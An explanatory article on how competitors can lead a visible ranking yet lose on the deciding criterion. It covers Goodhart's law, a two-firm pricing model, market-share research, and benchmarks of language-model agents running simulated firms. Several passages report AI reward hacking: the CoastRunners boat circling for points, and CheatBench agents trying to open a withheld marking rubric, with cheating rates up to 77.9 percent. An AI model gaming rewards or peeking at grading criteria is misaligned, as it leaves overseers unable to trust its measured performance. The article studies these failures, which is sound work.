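# When the scoreboard and the winning criterion differ: how competing agents can lead the visible ranking and still lose

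## Scoreboards, winning criteria and Goodhart's law

In a business simulation, several teams each run a virtual firm and sell to the same simulated customers. The teams may see a ranking by market share after every round, while the organiser gives the win to the firm with the highest valuation at the end. A team can then lead the ranking in every round and still lose, because some of the things that win sales, especially low prices, also reduce a firm's value.

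Real contests of this kind use company valuation to pick the winner. In ERPsim, a teaching game from HEC Montréal, student teams run a company with SAP's business software. ERPsim Lab (2025) ranks the teams in its competitions by company valuation, and SAP's *Awards and Recognition* sets the same condition for a winner's badge. Similar gaps between the visible ranking and the deciding measure occur in forecasting tournaments, machine-learning contests and tests of language-model agents (language models that use tools over many steps to pursue a goal).

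### The basic terms

The *scoreboard* is the score or ranking that competitors can see while they compete. The *winning criterion* is the measure that determines the winner, whether or not competitors can see it. A *proxy* is a measure that someone uses in place of what they care about because it is easier to observe. For example, a team that bases its decisions on its market-share rank in the hope of a high valuation is using the scoreboard as a proxy for the winning criterion.

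*Market share* is one firm's sales divided by all sales in the market, usually counted in units. Share of revenue differs from share of units when firms charge different prices, and both depend on the period measured. Two scoreboards can therefore both show "market share" but have different leaders. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) simulates a market in which AI systems compete for users' queries, and measures each system's share both cumulatively and over ten-step windows. The cumulative figures give one overall ordering, but in the short windows a system's share sometimes falls almost to zero and then recovers.

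*Valuation* is an estimate of what a firm is worth, and it depends on the definition used. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has language models run a cereal manufacturer for six rounds and values the firm with a dividend discount model, which adds up expected future dividends, counting later ones for less. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight firms in one market for 500 simulated days and uses a simpler formula: final cash plus the liquidation value of inventory, minus the firm's initial value of $516,000. Factory capacity, product knowledge and customer goodwill count for nothing unless they have already turned into cash or inventory. A firm that has just finished an expensive factory could therefore look strong under the dividend model and weak under the liquidation formula, so a team needs to know which definition applies before it can plan its last few rounds.

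An *absolute payoff* is what a competitor earns, regardless of what others earn. A *relative payoff* is what it earns minus what its rivals earn, or its rank among them. A competitor can do well on one and badly on the other. In CEO Arena, a fixed policy with no language model placed fourth of nine contestants while losing $47,300 on average. Grading schemes often turn an absolute result into a relative one. In a university course built on the business game Cesim, the winning criterion is cumulative shareholder return, according to Asija's *Week 2* slides. The best team in the section gets 20 points out of 20, and the others are marked by their distance from it. One team in the slides has a return of 22.04 and a grade of 17, because the leader reached 26.54. The same return would have earned 20 if it had been the highest in the section.

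### Three ways for a criterion to be hidden

People often call a winning criterion "hidden" without saying in what sense. It may never be disclosed, it may be disclosed but not displayed during play, or competitors may know it but no one measures it until the end.

When competitors don't know the winning criterion, following the scoreboard may be the most sensible thing they can do, but they also have a reason to look for the criterion. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes a drawing competition with a withheld marking rubric and a configuration file that reveals where the rubric is. Opening the rubric counts as cheating. Three of the nine agents tried to open it in every run, and three never tried.

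When competitors know the winning criterion but it isn't displayed, their likely mistake is misdirected attention. This applies to the opening case if the organiser announces at the start that valuation decides the winner and then displays only market share. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents each run a football club for 20 simulated years. At every pause, the agent receives a digest of its league position, points, cash and board confidence. But the result depends on a composite of honours, growth in net worth and squad value. Honours contribute 18 × ln(1 + H/60), where each league title adds 100 to H. For a club with no other honours, a first title adds about 17.7 to the score and a second about 8.7, although both look the same in the league table. An agent that knows this formula and still puts everything into a second title has the information it needs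 but isn't paying attention to it.

Delayed feedback is a separate difficulty, because an agent that knows the winning criterion and attends to it constantly may still misjudge which of today's decisions will improve its final result. CEO Arena shows this clearly, since its instructions state the sole objective and the formula. Agents revise their decisions every seven days, but extra capacity takes 21 to 49 days to build and innovation projects have median completion times of 45 to 150 days. An agent that starts one of the slowest projects on day 400 will more likely than not reach day 500 with it unfinished, and an unfinished project adds nothing to the final sum.

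A cheap way to tell these apart is to ask a competitor what decides the game and why it made its last move. A competitor that cannot name the criterion is ignorant of it. One that names valuation and then justifies a decision by its rank has an attention problem, and telling it the rule again will probably not help much. If it reasons about valuation throughout and gets the consequences wrong, the delay is the better suspect. (The faults can of course occur together.)

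### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises the proxy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. Below, M is the proxy (the scoreboard) and G is the goal (the winning criterion).

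The *regressional* variant arises from noise alone. Suppose M = G + noise. Whoever has the highest M probably has a high G, but probably also had favourable noise, so G will tend to be lower than M suggests. If goal and noise are both normally distributed with the same spread, a firm that is 10 points above average on the scoreboard will be only about 5 above average on the goal. In a contest, the firm with the largest share after one round owes its lead partly to quality and partly to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can escape this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician can estimate the noise and discount for it. Both seem right, because the gap is always there but its average size is predictable, and the scoreboard leader is still the best guess for the winner.

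In the *extremal* variant, the relation between M and G holds over the ordinary range and changes outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model has G = M + x up to some limit a, and G = M + y beyond it. For example, market share might track valuation while firms sell from their existing factories, but stop tracking it once a firm has to build a second factory to sell more. The break is harder to anticipate than noise because data from the ordinary range show little sign of it.

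The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever connected it to the goal. In a contest between firms, a good product raises both market share and valuation, but handing out free samples raises only market share. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better.

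In the *adversarial* variant, a second party with different aims exploits the measure. If a contest organiser counts units shipped, a firm that knows this can send goods to a friendly buyer, who returns them after the count. The traditional example, which may not be historical, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Which variants of Goodhart's law can affect a party depends on whether it selects or intervenes. An organiser who only picks the firm at the top of the scoreboard is selecting, and can suffer regressional and extremal failures. A competitor who acts in order to climb the scoreboard is intervening, and can suffer causal failures as well.

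In the noise model of *On Goodhart's law*, the severity of the problem depends on the tails of the discrepancy between M and G. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law is weak, and a higher M still goes with a higher G, though with diminishing force. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), then among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a *lower* G. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They discuss general-purpose AI, where nobody can specify the intended goal in full. The problem is less severe in a business simulation, because the organiser has an exact valuation formula, and a team that knows it can at least estimate where further share starts to cost more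 than it brings in. The argument of Maier, Maier and David applies best to contests with an undisclosed criterion.

### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known early example in AI comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI (2016), describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect racing and used it as the reward.

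The agent found an isolated lagoon and kept driving in a large circle there, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

Google DeepMind (2020) later explained the behaviour as a side effect of rewarding intermediate steps, which can change the best strategy unless the rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that every position has a fixed value and the agent's reward for each move is the change in value. A boat that returns to its starting point therefore gains nothing overall, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave new points on each lap.

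Of the four variants, the extremal one fits best. Among players who steer for the finish, those who get further probably hit more targets, so score and progress go together, but circling in a lagoon is far outside that normal range of play. Unlike in the market-share example, the agent was not neglecting a criterion it knew about, because its reward never included finishing the race. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race.

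The boat also did nothing adversarial. As late as 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That reason no longer holds. Phan and colleagues gave nine current agents tasks designed to offer an opportunity to cheat, and measured overall cheating rates between 11.2 and 77.9 percent.

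### What rivals add

The CoastRunners agent could presumably have earned much the same points with no other boat on the water, but what a firm earns from an action in a shared market depends on what its rivals do. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same 100 business problems twice, once against scripted firms and once against one another. The same model came first in both settings on only 21 of the problems.

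*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) builds this dependence into a model of AI developers who compete on head-to-head rankings. A developer's chance of beating a rival at some skill is σ(own capability − rival's capability), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Each developer maximises its average chance of winning minus the cost of its investment. The curve is steepest where the two are level, so the same improvement adds most against an equal rival. With the standard logistic curve, raising a capability by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of beating an equal rival, but less than half a point against a rival 3 units ahead or behind.

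Rivals can also push a competitor into a Goodhart failure that it would not have reached alone. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cases where an agent that could have achieved good results does worse because of what other agents do, whether or not any of them intends harm. In his simplest model, the proxy tracks the goal up to a limit and reverses beyond it. If the limit is 10 and three firms each push the market by 4, the total is 12, and further gains on the proxy harm the goal. Yet any of the firms could have tested its policy alone, or alongside one rival, and found it sound.

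Rank also depends on how rivals perform, so a firm can climb without improving. If a firm sells 100 units in a market of 500, its share is 20 percent. When two rivals run out of stock and total sales fall to 400, its share rises to 25 percent, perhaps enough for first place, though it still sells only 100 units. The climb is worth nothing in itself if the winning criterion is an absolute payoff, such as cash, but under a relative payoff the firm gains from its rivals' losses. A firm can also improve its product, sales and valuation and still drop two places because others improved faster.

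Goodhart's law does not explain everything that goes wrong in such a market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes this point about over-optimisation generally, which helps explain some multi-agent risks but not others. A firm that led on market share but lost on valuation may have followed a bad proxy or faced a rival with lower costs, and the final ranking alone is not enough to tell which.

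## How a firm can lead on market share and trail on valuation

When two firms have the same costs and equally attractive products, neither can win by being more efficient, so any gap in their final values comes from their decisions. Suppose firms A and B each make their product for 10 dollars a unit and choose a price once a year. Each firm sells

q_i = 100 − 2p_i + p_j

units, where p_i is its own price and p_j its rival's. A firm loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its own price, and gains one for every dollar its rival adds.

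### What a price cut does to share and value

Firm A's yearly profit is its margin times its sales, or (p_A − 10)(100 − 2p_A + p_B). Setting the derivative with respect to p_A to zero gives A's most profitable price for any price of B's:

p_A = 30 + p_B/4

B's best price follows the same rule with the letters swapped. Both rules hold only when each firm charges 40, since 30 + 40/4 = 40. This is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Each firm sells 60 units at a margin of 30 and earns 1,800 a year.

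To get from profit to valuation, assume each firm pays out all its profit every year forever and investors discount future money at 10 percent a year. A constant yearly payment that never ends, called a *perpetuity*, is then worth the payment divided by 0.10, so each firm is worth 18,000.

Now let B stay at 40 while A cuts its price and keeps it there.

| A's price | A's units | B's units | A's share | A's profit | B's profit | A's value | B's value |
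|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 50.0% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 30 | 80 | 50 | 61.5% | 1,600 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| 25 | 90 | 45 | 66.7% | 1,350 | 1,350 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 71.4% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

Outselling B, being worth more than B, and being worth as much as possible are three different tests of A's success. At a price of 30, A outsells B and is worth more than B, but it is worth 2,000 less than if it had kept its price at 40. Below 25, A still outsells B but is worth less than B. Whether the cut to 30 was a mistake therefore depends on the winning criterion. An organiser who awards the prize to the more valuable firm would still choose A, while an owner who cares only about A's own value would prefer a price of 40.

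The lead in value reverses because A's price cuts affect the two firms' earnings differently. When A cuts its price from 40 to 30, it loses 10 on each of the 60 units it was already selling, or 600, and earns a margin of 20 on 20 additional units, or 400, for a net loss of 200. B keeps its margin of 30 but loses 10 sales, which costs it 300. The next cut, from 30 to 20, costs A 800 on existing sales and brings in only 200 from new ones, for a net loss of 600, while B again loses 300. Each further cut applies to more units and leaves a thinner margin on the new ones, even as A's share keeps rising.

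Small price cuts are hard to recognise as mistakes. At a price of 39, A earns 1,798, only 2 less than the maximum, and already has a 51.2 percent market share. A team that checks its profit after such a cut would see that it had barely fallen, and might conclude that the next cut will cost just as little.

In practice B would probably change its price in response. Its most profitable response to A's price of 20 is 30 + 20/4 = 35. A then sells 95 units and earns 950, while B sells 50 and earns 1,250. A still leads on market share, with 65.5 percent of sales, but trails on value, at 9,500 against B's 12,500. The gap in value has grown from 2,000 to 3,000. When B responds this way, A trails on value at any price below 28, instead of 25.

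A ranking by revenue would give A less reason to cut its price than a ranking by units would. With B's price at 40, A's share of revenue is 54.5 percent at a price of 30 and 55.6 percent at 20. It peaks near a price of 22 and declines at lower prices, whereas A's share of units rises with every cut. A revenue ranking would still put A first at 20, where it is worth less than B.

### Advertising, capacity, stock and debt

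A can also gain share by advertising while keeping its price at 40. Suppose it spends 600 a year on a campaign that brings in 15 customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. They add 450 in margin, which is 150 less than the campaign costs, so A's profit falls to 1,650. A now has 55.6 percent of sales and is worth 16,500, while B, which has lost no customers, is still worth 18,000. The campaign would raise A's profit only if it brought in more than 20 customers.

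Extra sales may also require extra capacity, which is hard to get rid of later. If A builds enough capacity for 100 units to serve demand at a price of 20, then raises its price back to 40, 40 units of capacity go unused. At an upkeep of 5 per unit, this idle capacity costs 200 a year, or 2,000 in value. Some evidence suggests that firms can earn more by giving up share when demand swings. Armstrong and Green (2007), in *Competitor-oriented Objectives*, describe a study of 42 manufacturing businesses that went through a boom and a bust between 1974 and 1977. Those that gave up share during the boom to keep their sales stable earned more in the downturn. Avoiding idle capacity is a plausible reason, though there could be others. Expanding first and shrinking later is not always ruinous, either. In the simulated market of Yan and colleagues, an agent that spent heavily on marketing and capacity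 to sustain high sales, then downsized as demand weakened, still finished second of nine.

Stock protects market share, because customers who find an empty shelf may buy from a rival, but it ties up cash. If A makes 100 units and sells 80, the 20 left over cost it 200 to make. An organiser who counts leftover stock at 4 a unit would value them at only 80. But if A holds too little stock, it loses 30 in margin on every sale it misses at a price of 40. A sensible firm therefore keeps some spare stock during the game and runs it down before the end.

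Debt can reverse A's lead in valuation. At a price of 30, A's business is worth 16,000 and B's is worth 15,000. But if A borrowed 2,000 to build the capacity for its extra customers, its owners' stake is worth only 14,000, and A leads on share while trailing on valuation. One can subtract either the debt from the value of the business or the interest from the yearly profit, but doing both would count the debt twice. Borrowing also adds a risk that the perpetuity leaves out, because a firm that cannot pay its lenders may not survive to collect its later profits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should You Use Market Share as a Metric?* points out that General Motors was the world's biggest carmaker before it filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2009. Its size did not prevent the bankruptcy, though the case doesn't show that chasing share caused it.

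### The dividend discount formula

A perpetuity treats every year alike, so it cannot describe a firm that gives up profit now to earn more later. The dividend discount model, which Zhang and colleagues use to rank their simulated firms, lets each year differ. In its general form,

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where D₁ is the dividend one year from now, D₂ the dividend in two years, and so on, and r is the yearly discount rate. If dividends grow at a constant rate g that is lower than r, the sum simplifies to

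V = D₁/(r − g)

and with no growth it becomes the perpetuity used above.

Under the formula, a firm with a large share and thin profits needs its dividends to grow to reach a high valuation. If A charges 20, its dividend is 1,000, and with r at 10 percent the firm is worth 10,000 if the dividend never grows. If the dividend grew by about 4.4 percent a year forever, A would be worth 18,000, the same as if it charged 40. In a simulation that values firms after the last round, all of these dividends lie in the future, so someone has to estimate them. If the organiser projects them from the final round's profit, a firm still charging 20 in that round is valued as though it would charge 20 forever. A team would then want to raise its price before the end.

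### When share pays for itself

A temporary price cut can recover the profit it gives up even if it leaves only a small lasting advantage. Suppose A charges 20 for one year, earns 1,000 instead of 1,800, and then goes back to 40. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra 80 a year from then on makes up for the lost 800. With a margin of 30 per unit, that takes fewer than three of the 40 additional sales A made during the cut. If only five rounds remain and only cash counts, A needs about 211 in extra profit per round, which means keeping about seven of the 40.

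Such an advantage can come from *switching costs*, the money and trouble it takes a customer to change supplier, which let a firm keep customers after it raises its price again. It can also come from *network effects*. A messaging service, for example, becomes more useful to each person as more people join, so a lead in users attracts more users without further discounts. In the two-firm example, either effect would raise the 100 in A's demand equation after a year of high sales.

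A *learning curve* describes how a firm's unit cost falls as it gains experience making a product. On an "80 percent" curve, each doubling of total past output cuts unit cost by 20 percent. If both firms start level and A sells 100 units for every 40 of B's, A's unit cost will be about 7.45 when B's is 10. At a price of 20, A's profit is then about 1,255 instead of 1,000. That is just above B's 1,200 but far below the 1,800 that A gave up, so A would need to raise its price at some point to benefit. The advantage also shrinks if rivals copy what A has learned or quickly build up enough output to cut their own costs the same way. Armstrong and Green quote the economist Marvin Lieberman's conclusion that the incentives from experience curves "often intensify competition and reduce profits".

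Economies of scale lower a firm's unit cost when it produces more in a given year, even if it has produced little before. At a price of 20, A would have to cut its unit cost from 10 to 8 to match B's profit, and to 2 to earn 1,800 again. Managers should also check that these economies exist in their business. An hour of consulting, for example, does not get much cheaper to provide as a firm sells more hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

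### The evidence on share and profit

Outside a simulation nobody can hold costs and products equal, so researchers compare firms with different market shares and try to work out whether the larger ones earn more *because* of their share. Much of the early work used data from the Profit Impact of Marketing Strategy project, or PIMS, which began in 1972. Its questionnaire covered single business units instead of whole companies and recorded each unit's strategy, market and finances over four years (Farris and Moore, 2004, *The Profit Impact of Marketing Strategy Project*).

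*Market Share: A Key to Profitability* (Buzzell, Gale and Sultan, 1975) made famous the finding that market share and profitability tend to rise together. In the PIMS data, a market share 10 percentage points higher went with a return on investment (ROI, or profit divided by capital invested) about 5 points higher. Consultants soon recommended building share as a strategy.

*PIMS and the market share effect* (Christen and Gatignon, 2004) recounts a theoretical objection to this advice. If share reliably brought profit, every firm that knew this would compete harder for share, and the competition would eliminate the profit unless something limited the competition. The same thing happens in the two-firm example. If B also cuts to 20, both firms sell 80 units, the shares return to 50 percent, and each firm earns 800.

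A second line of criticism concerned the statistics. Jacobson and Aaker (1985), in *Is Market Share All That It's Cracked Up to Be?*, reanalyzed the PIMS data and concluded that a large part of the association between share and profit was spurious, because some third factor produced both. De Wit and Steyn (1988), in *The relationship between return on investment and the market share*, give good management as an example, since a well-run business tends to sell more and to earn more on each sale. Controlling for earlier ROI helps, because a well-run business probably had a high ROI in the past too. When Jacobson and Aaker did this, the direct effect of share was much smaller than in previous studies. Jacobson (1988), in *Distinguishing among Competing Theories of the Market Share Effect*, controlled more fully for unobserved factors and could not distinguish the effect from zero.

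These corrections may have gone too far. Jacobson and Aaker held constant some factors that were themselves components of ROI. If share raises profit by lowering some cost, holding that cost constant removes the benefit from the estimate. Other researchers pointed this out in 1992, and Jacobson and Aaker accepted in *Composite Dependent Variables and the Market Share Effect* (1993) that their model was open to the bias. Christen and Gatignon examined a different correction, which compares year-to-year changes to remove anything constant about a business. When they tested it on simulated data with a known share effect, it underestimated that effect. One possible reason is that share moves little in a year, so measurement errors make up a large part of each recorded change.

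Later reviews express the relationship as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in profit associated with a 1 percent change in share (from 20 to 20.2 percent of the market, say). In *An Analysis of the Market Share-Profitability Relationship*, Szymanski, Bharadwaj and Varadarajan (1993) combined 276 elasticities from 48 studies and found a mean of 0.20, with a range from −0.16 to 0.84. They thought that the effect could be an artefact in studies that accounted for intangible strengths of the firm. In *When Does Market Share Matter?*, Edeling and Himme (2018) covered 863 elasticities from 89 studies and found a mean of 0.132. The 1975 result implies an elasticity of about 0.67 for a business with a 20 percent share and a 15 percent ROI, roughly five times the 2018 mean.

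Edeling and Himme also compare their figure with average elasticities of 0.33 for brands and 0.72 for customer relationships. In *Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability* (2018), they recommend that firms spend 61 percent of the marketing budget on customer relationships, 28 percent on brands and 11 percent on share. These percentages are proportional to the three elasticities but don't account for what a 1 percent improvement in each would cost, so they are a weak guide to spending.

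An average elasticity also combines firms that won their share in different ways. In the two-firm example, cutting the price from 40 to 30 raises A's share by 23 percent and lowers its profit by 11 percent, an elasticity of about −0.5. In the review, 18 percent of the findings were negative. The rest of the sample probably contains many firms that gained share because customers liked what they sold, and their results are weak evidence of what a price cut does.

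The most direct evidence on this point comes from Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego (2022), in *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit*. They followed 244 listed American firms from 2000 to 2013 and related each firm's share of revenue to its profit the following year, controlling for its size, its advertising and research spending, market growth, and fixed differences between firms. The elasticity was 0.137, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. They also compared industries that had lost a firm to bankruptcy with industries that had not. Survivors can gain share from such an exit without doing anything to earn it. The relationship remained positive, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to good management.

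They then tested why share helps. Market power (the ability to keep prices above costs), perceived quality and operating efficiency together accounted for 77 percent of the effect. Market power made up 63 percent of that portion, perceived quality 34 percent and efficiency 3 percent. The market power figure calls for some caution because the measure is based on how far a firm's profit exceeds what its costs would predict in its industry. The low figure for efficiency weakens the argument that share helps through scale and learning. For most firms in the sample, economies of scale came from the firm's absolute size, and a large firm can have a small share of a huge market. But the average firm was 45 years old, and learning should matter more for new firms, including those in a business simulation. Share was also worth more where switching costs were high, as theory predicts.

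Despite the finding on perceived quality, *Reexamining the Market Share—Customer Satisfaction Relationship* found that a high share strongly predicted lower customer satisfaction later, largely because a bigger customer base has more varied tastes. Selling several brands reduced the problem. Studies also disagree about services. Edeling and Himme found lower elasticities for service firms than for manufacturers, whereas Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend share goals for non-banking service firms, whose customers find quality hard to judge in advance.

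Revenue share predicted profit in this study, but unit share did not. When firms "bought" share by lowering their prices, higher share predicted lower profit. *When Does Market Share Translate to Higher Profits?* (2021), the same researchers' summary for managers, advises against ever using unit share as a measure, and against buying share even in industries where higher share generally goes with higher profit. It adds that firms seldom buy share, so the result for bought share presumably rests on fewer cases than the average does.

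The field evidence on whether a firm should make share its goal is thinner. Armstrong and Green report on 20 large American companies whose managers described their pricing objectives in interviews in the 1940s and 1950s. Two raters scored each company from 1 (aims only at profit) to 11 (aims only at increasing its share). In each of five nine-year periods between 1938 and 1982, companies with higher scores tended to have lower ROI, with rank correlations between −0.37 and −0.54. All four companies that aimed only at profit survived, while four of the six that aimed only at share failed. However, the sample is small and the industries differ. The companies that aimed at profit included DuPont and General Electric, while those that aimed at share included a meat packer and a grocery chain, which might have earned less under any objective. Experiments avoid these industry differences by giving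 every manager the same market, and managers who can see their rivals' results still often accept a lower profit to beat them.

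## What business simulations with language-model agents show

When language-model agents run the firms in a simulation, researchers can give every manager the same starting position, record every sale and payment, and rerun the same market with one manager replaced. This lets them check whether the firm that sells the most also wins. Several recent studies found that ranking agents by sales gives a different order from ranking them by the winning criterion. These studies do not show that seeing a market-share ranking caused the difference, because none compares agents that see one with agents that don't.

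### More sales and a lower score

In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues score each of the eight firms on the change in its cash and stock over 500 days. The firms sell three products, at opening prices of $40, $75 and $135, to a shared pool of about 690 potential purchases a day. A customer who likes none of the offers buys nothing. Each agent can query its own company's records, see its rivals' prices, read market indexes that are a week old, and pay for rough estimates of customer demand. It cannot see its rivals' sales or cash, so it has no ranking to follow. Its instructions name the score as its only objective.

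Eight language models and one fixed policy each played in 24 markets. Only three of the nine made money on average. The table gives their averages per market, with money in thousands of dollars.

| Agent | Units delivered | Revenue | Spending | Of which marketing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29,766 | 1,839 | 1,726 | 82 | 98.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23,252 | 1,461 | 1,329 | 36 | 116.9 |
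| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20,954 | 1,280 | 1,259 | 85 | 8.0 |

Sol delivered 28 percent more units than Astra but finished $18,500 behind it. Sol took in about $378,000 more and spent about $397,000 more. Marketing and new capacity account for $74,000 of the extra spending, and the cost of the goods presumably accounts for most of the rest. In the price example, firm A gained share by accepting a thinner margin. Sol seems to have given up profit mainly through its larger marketing and capacity budgets, since the two agents earned nearly the same revenue per unit, about $62 for Sol and $63 for Astra.

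Both agents seem to have kept the objective in mind. On day 231 of one market, Sol wrote in its notes "Don't keep unused capacity just for terminal value" and then reduced its capacity. In another, Astra stopped all reordering on day 490 and sold down its stock, which raised its cash from about $549,000 to $583,000 in the last ten days. So Sol outsold Astra but scored lower, even though there was no scoreboard to distract it. If a firm did the same in a contest with a visible share ranking, an observer could not tell from its results alone whether the ranking had influenced it or it had misjudged what extra customers were worth.

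Astra's lead over Sol is modest, but it persisted when Yan and colleagues reran nine of the markets twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. Astra's average was $4,000 to $38,000 higher than Sol's in the original runs and both repeats.

Qwen scored higher when it sold more on about the same marketing budget, so high sales are not in themselves a bad sign. It delivered about 24,200 units on average in the 11 markets where it made a profit and 18,200 in the 13 where it made a loss, with a marketing budget of about $85,000 in both groups. Sol's additional sales, by contrast, came with a marketing budget more than twice Astra's.

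Some of the worst results had little to do with market share and came from spending errors that would make a firm lose under almost any criterion. In one market, Doubao Seed 1.8 set its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each, spent $469,000 on stock the next day, and was left with $57 in cash. It went bankrupt four days later, holding goods worth about $152,000 under the score formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro once raised its development and marketing budgets to a combined $138,000 a day and was bankrupt within three days.

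### What an agent does to its rivals

A high score can reflect good decisions or weak competition, so Yan and colleagues use *matched replacement* to measure what an agent itself contributes. They run a market with all eight language models, then rerun it with the same random seed but replace one agent with a fixed policy called Rule. The other seven agents stay in place and can adapt to the change. Rule charges the opening prices, keeps small stock targets, spends $50 a day on marketing and never reacts to rivals.

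For Sol, the comparison gives three quantities:

- Sol's private gain is its own score minus the score Rule gets in the same seat.
- Sol's effect on a rival is the rival's score with Sol in the market, minus its score with Rule there instead. This is an *externality*, the effect of one competitor's actions on the results of the others.
- Sol's effect on the whole market is its private gain plus its effects on all seven rivals.

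The results below are averages over three seeds, in thousands of dollars.

| Agent | Private gain | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116.4 | +350.3 | +466.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +131.6 | −221.2 | −89.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23.3 | +133.6 | +156.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55.0 | −518.3 | −573.3 |

Sol's private gain is larger than Astra's even though its average score is lower. The average score covers all 24 markets in which an agent played, while the private gain is what the agent earned in the three markets with all eight language models, minus what Rule earned in the same seat. Each private gain is based on only three pairs of runs, so a difference of $15,000 is weak evidence that Sol gains more.

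The two agents differ more in their effects on rivals. In every seed, both attracted more consumer orders than Rule did in their place. Sol gained between 13,000 and 16,400 extra orders, and Astra gained 6,200 to 7,200. Sol's rivals together lost about $1,066,000 in revenue and cut their spending by $882,000, so they ended up worse off. Astra's rivals lost $437,000 in revenue but cut their spending by $793,000, so they ended up better off. This is possible because a firm that loses money on what it spends can gain by spending less, and two thirds of all the firms in the main experiment finished with a loss.

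If the winning criterion is a relative payoff, harming rivals counts in an agent's favour. Replacing Rule with Sol in a seat improves that seat's result relative to the average rival by about $163,000, while replacing Rule with Astra improves it by only $66,000. Sol, which has the higher sales, therefore looks much stronger than Astra by this measure.

These effects also vary with the seed and the stand-in used for comparison. In one of the three seeds, Sol's rivals did better with Sol than with Rule. Yan and colleagues also tried a second stand-in, which never changes its opening settings, in one seed. Compared with this passive firm, Sol still cost its rivals about $354,000. Astra had helped its rivals by $170,000 compared with Rule in that seed, but it cost them $152,000 compared with the passive firm. Sol's harm to rivals is therefore better supported than Astra's benefit to them, at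 least in that seed.

The effects between individual pairs of agents are noisier still. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation across five comparisons in only four of the 56 pairs. One of the four is DeepSeek V4 Pro's effect on Doubao, which may involve price-following. Doubao responded to DeepSeek's prices in all three markets with the full set of language models, and in one note it gave its reason as "matching company-2 to boost demand". In one market it matched DeepSeek's list prices of $72 and $130, then added discounts that lowered its own prices to $67 and $120. Yan and colleagues compared Doubao's results with those from runs where Rule took DeepSeek's seat, up to the point where Doubao left the market in either run. Doubao's revenue and gross profit were lower with DeepSeek in all three seeds. Yan and colleagues offer price-following as a hypothesis, since DeepSeek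 could also have taken customers from Doubao in other ways.

In another of the four pairs, Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet scored $135,000 less on average when Sol was in the market. Part of that drop came from Sonnet's own response. It spent more on product development and innovation in all three seeds when Sol was present, and in one market it justified a further innovation project in its notes while its gross profit was still below its running costs. A rival can therefore lower a firm's score both by taking its customers and by prompting it to spend more than it can afford on competing for them.

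### A different leader against different opponents

If rivals matter this much, a ranking against one set of opponents is only a proxy for the ranking against another. ERPBench tests this with its simulated cereal manufacturer, which sells 12 products through three channels. Before each of the six rounds, an agent receives its firm's current state and can use tools to look up finances, stock, market prices, demand, raw materials and carbon costs. It then sets prices, production, purchases, marketing and financing. Zhang and colleagues rank the agents by the firm's valuation after the last round. They don't state what objective the agents received or mention any ranking shown during play.

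In the *Solo* setting, each language model faces five scripted firms, whose policies range from risk-averse to aggressive. In the *Arena* setting, all six language models share a market. DeepSeek-V4-Flash led Solo with an average valuation of 252 million, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led Arena with 264 million. On 35 of the 100 problems, DeepSeek won in Solo and Gemini won in Arena. The two settings had the same winner on only 21 problems, compared with about 17 expected if each setting's winner were drawn at random from the six models.

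Even within the Solo setting, Gemini's position depends on how one summarises the results. It was last of the six by average valuation, at 169 million, but third by average rank, at 3.5. It came last on 22 percent of the problems, and some very low valuations there probably pulled its average valuation down. In Arena it was first on both measures and never came last on a problem.

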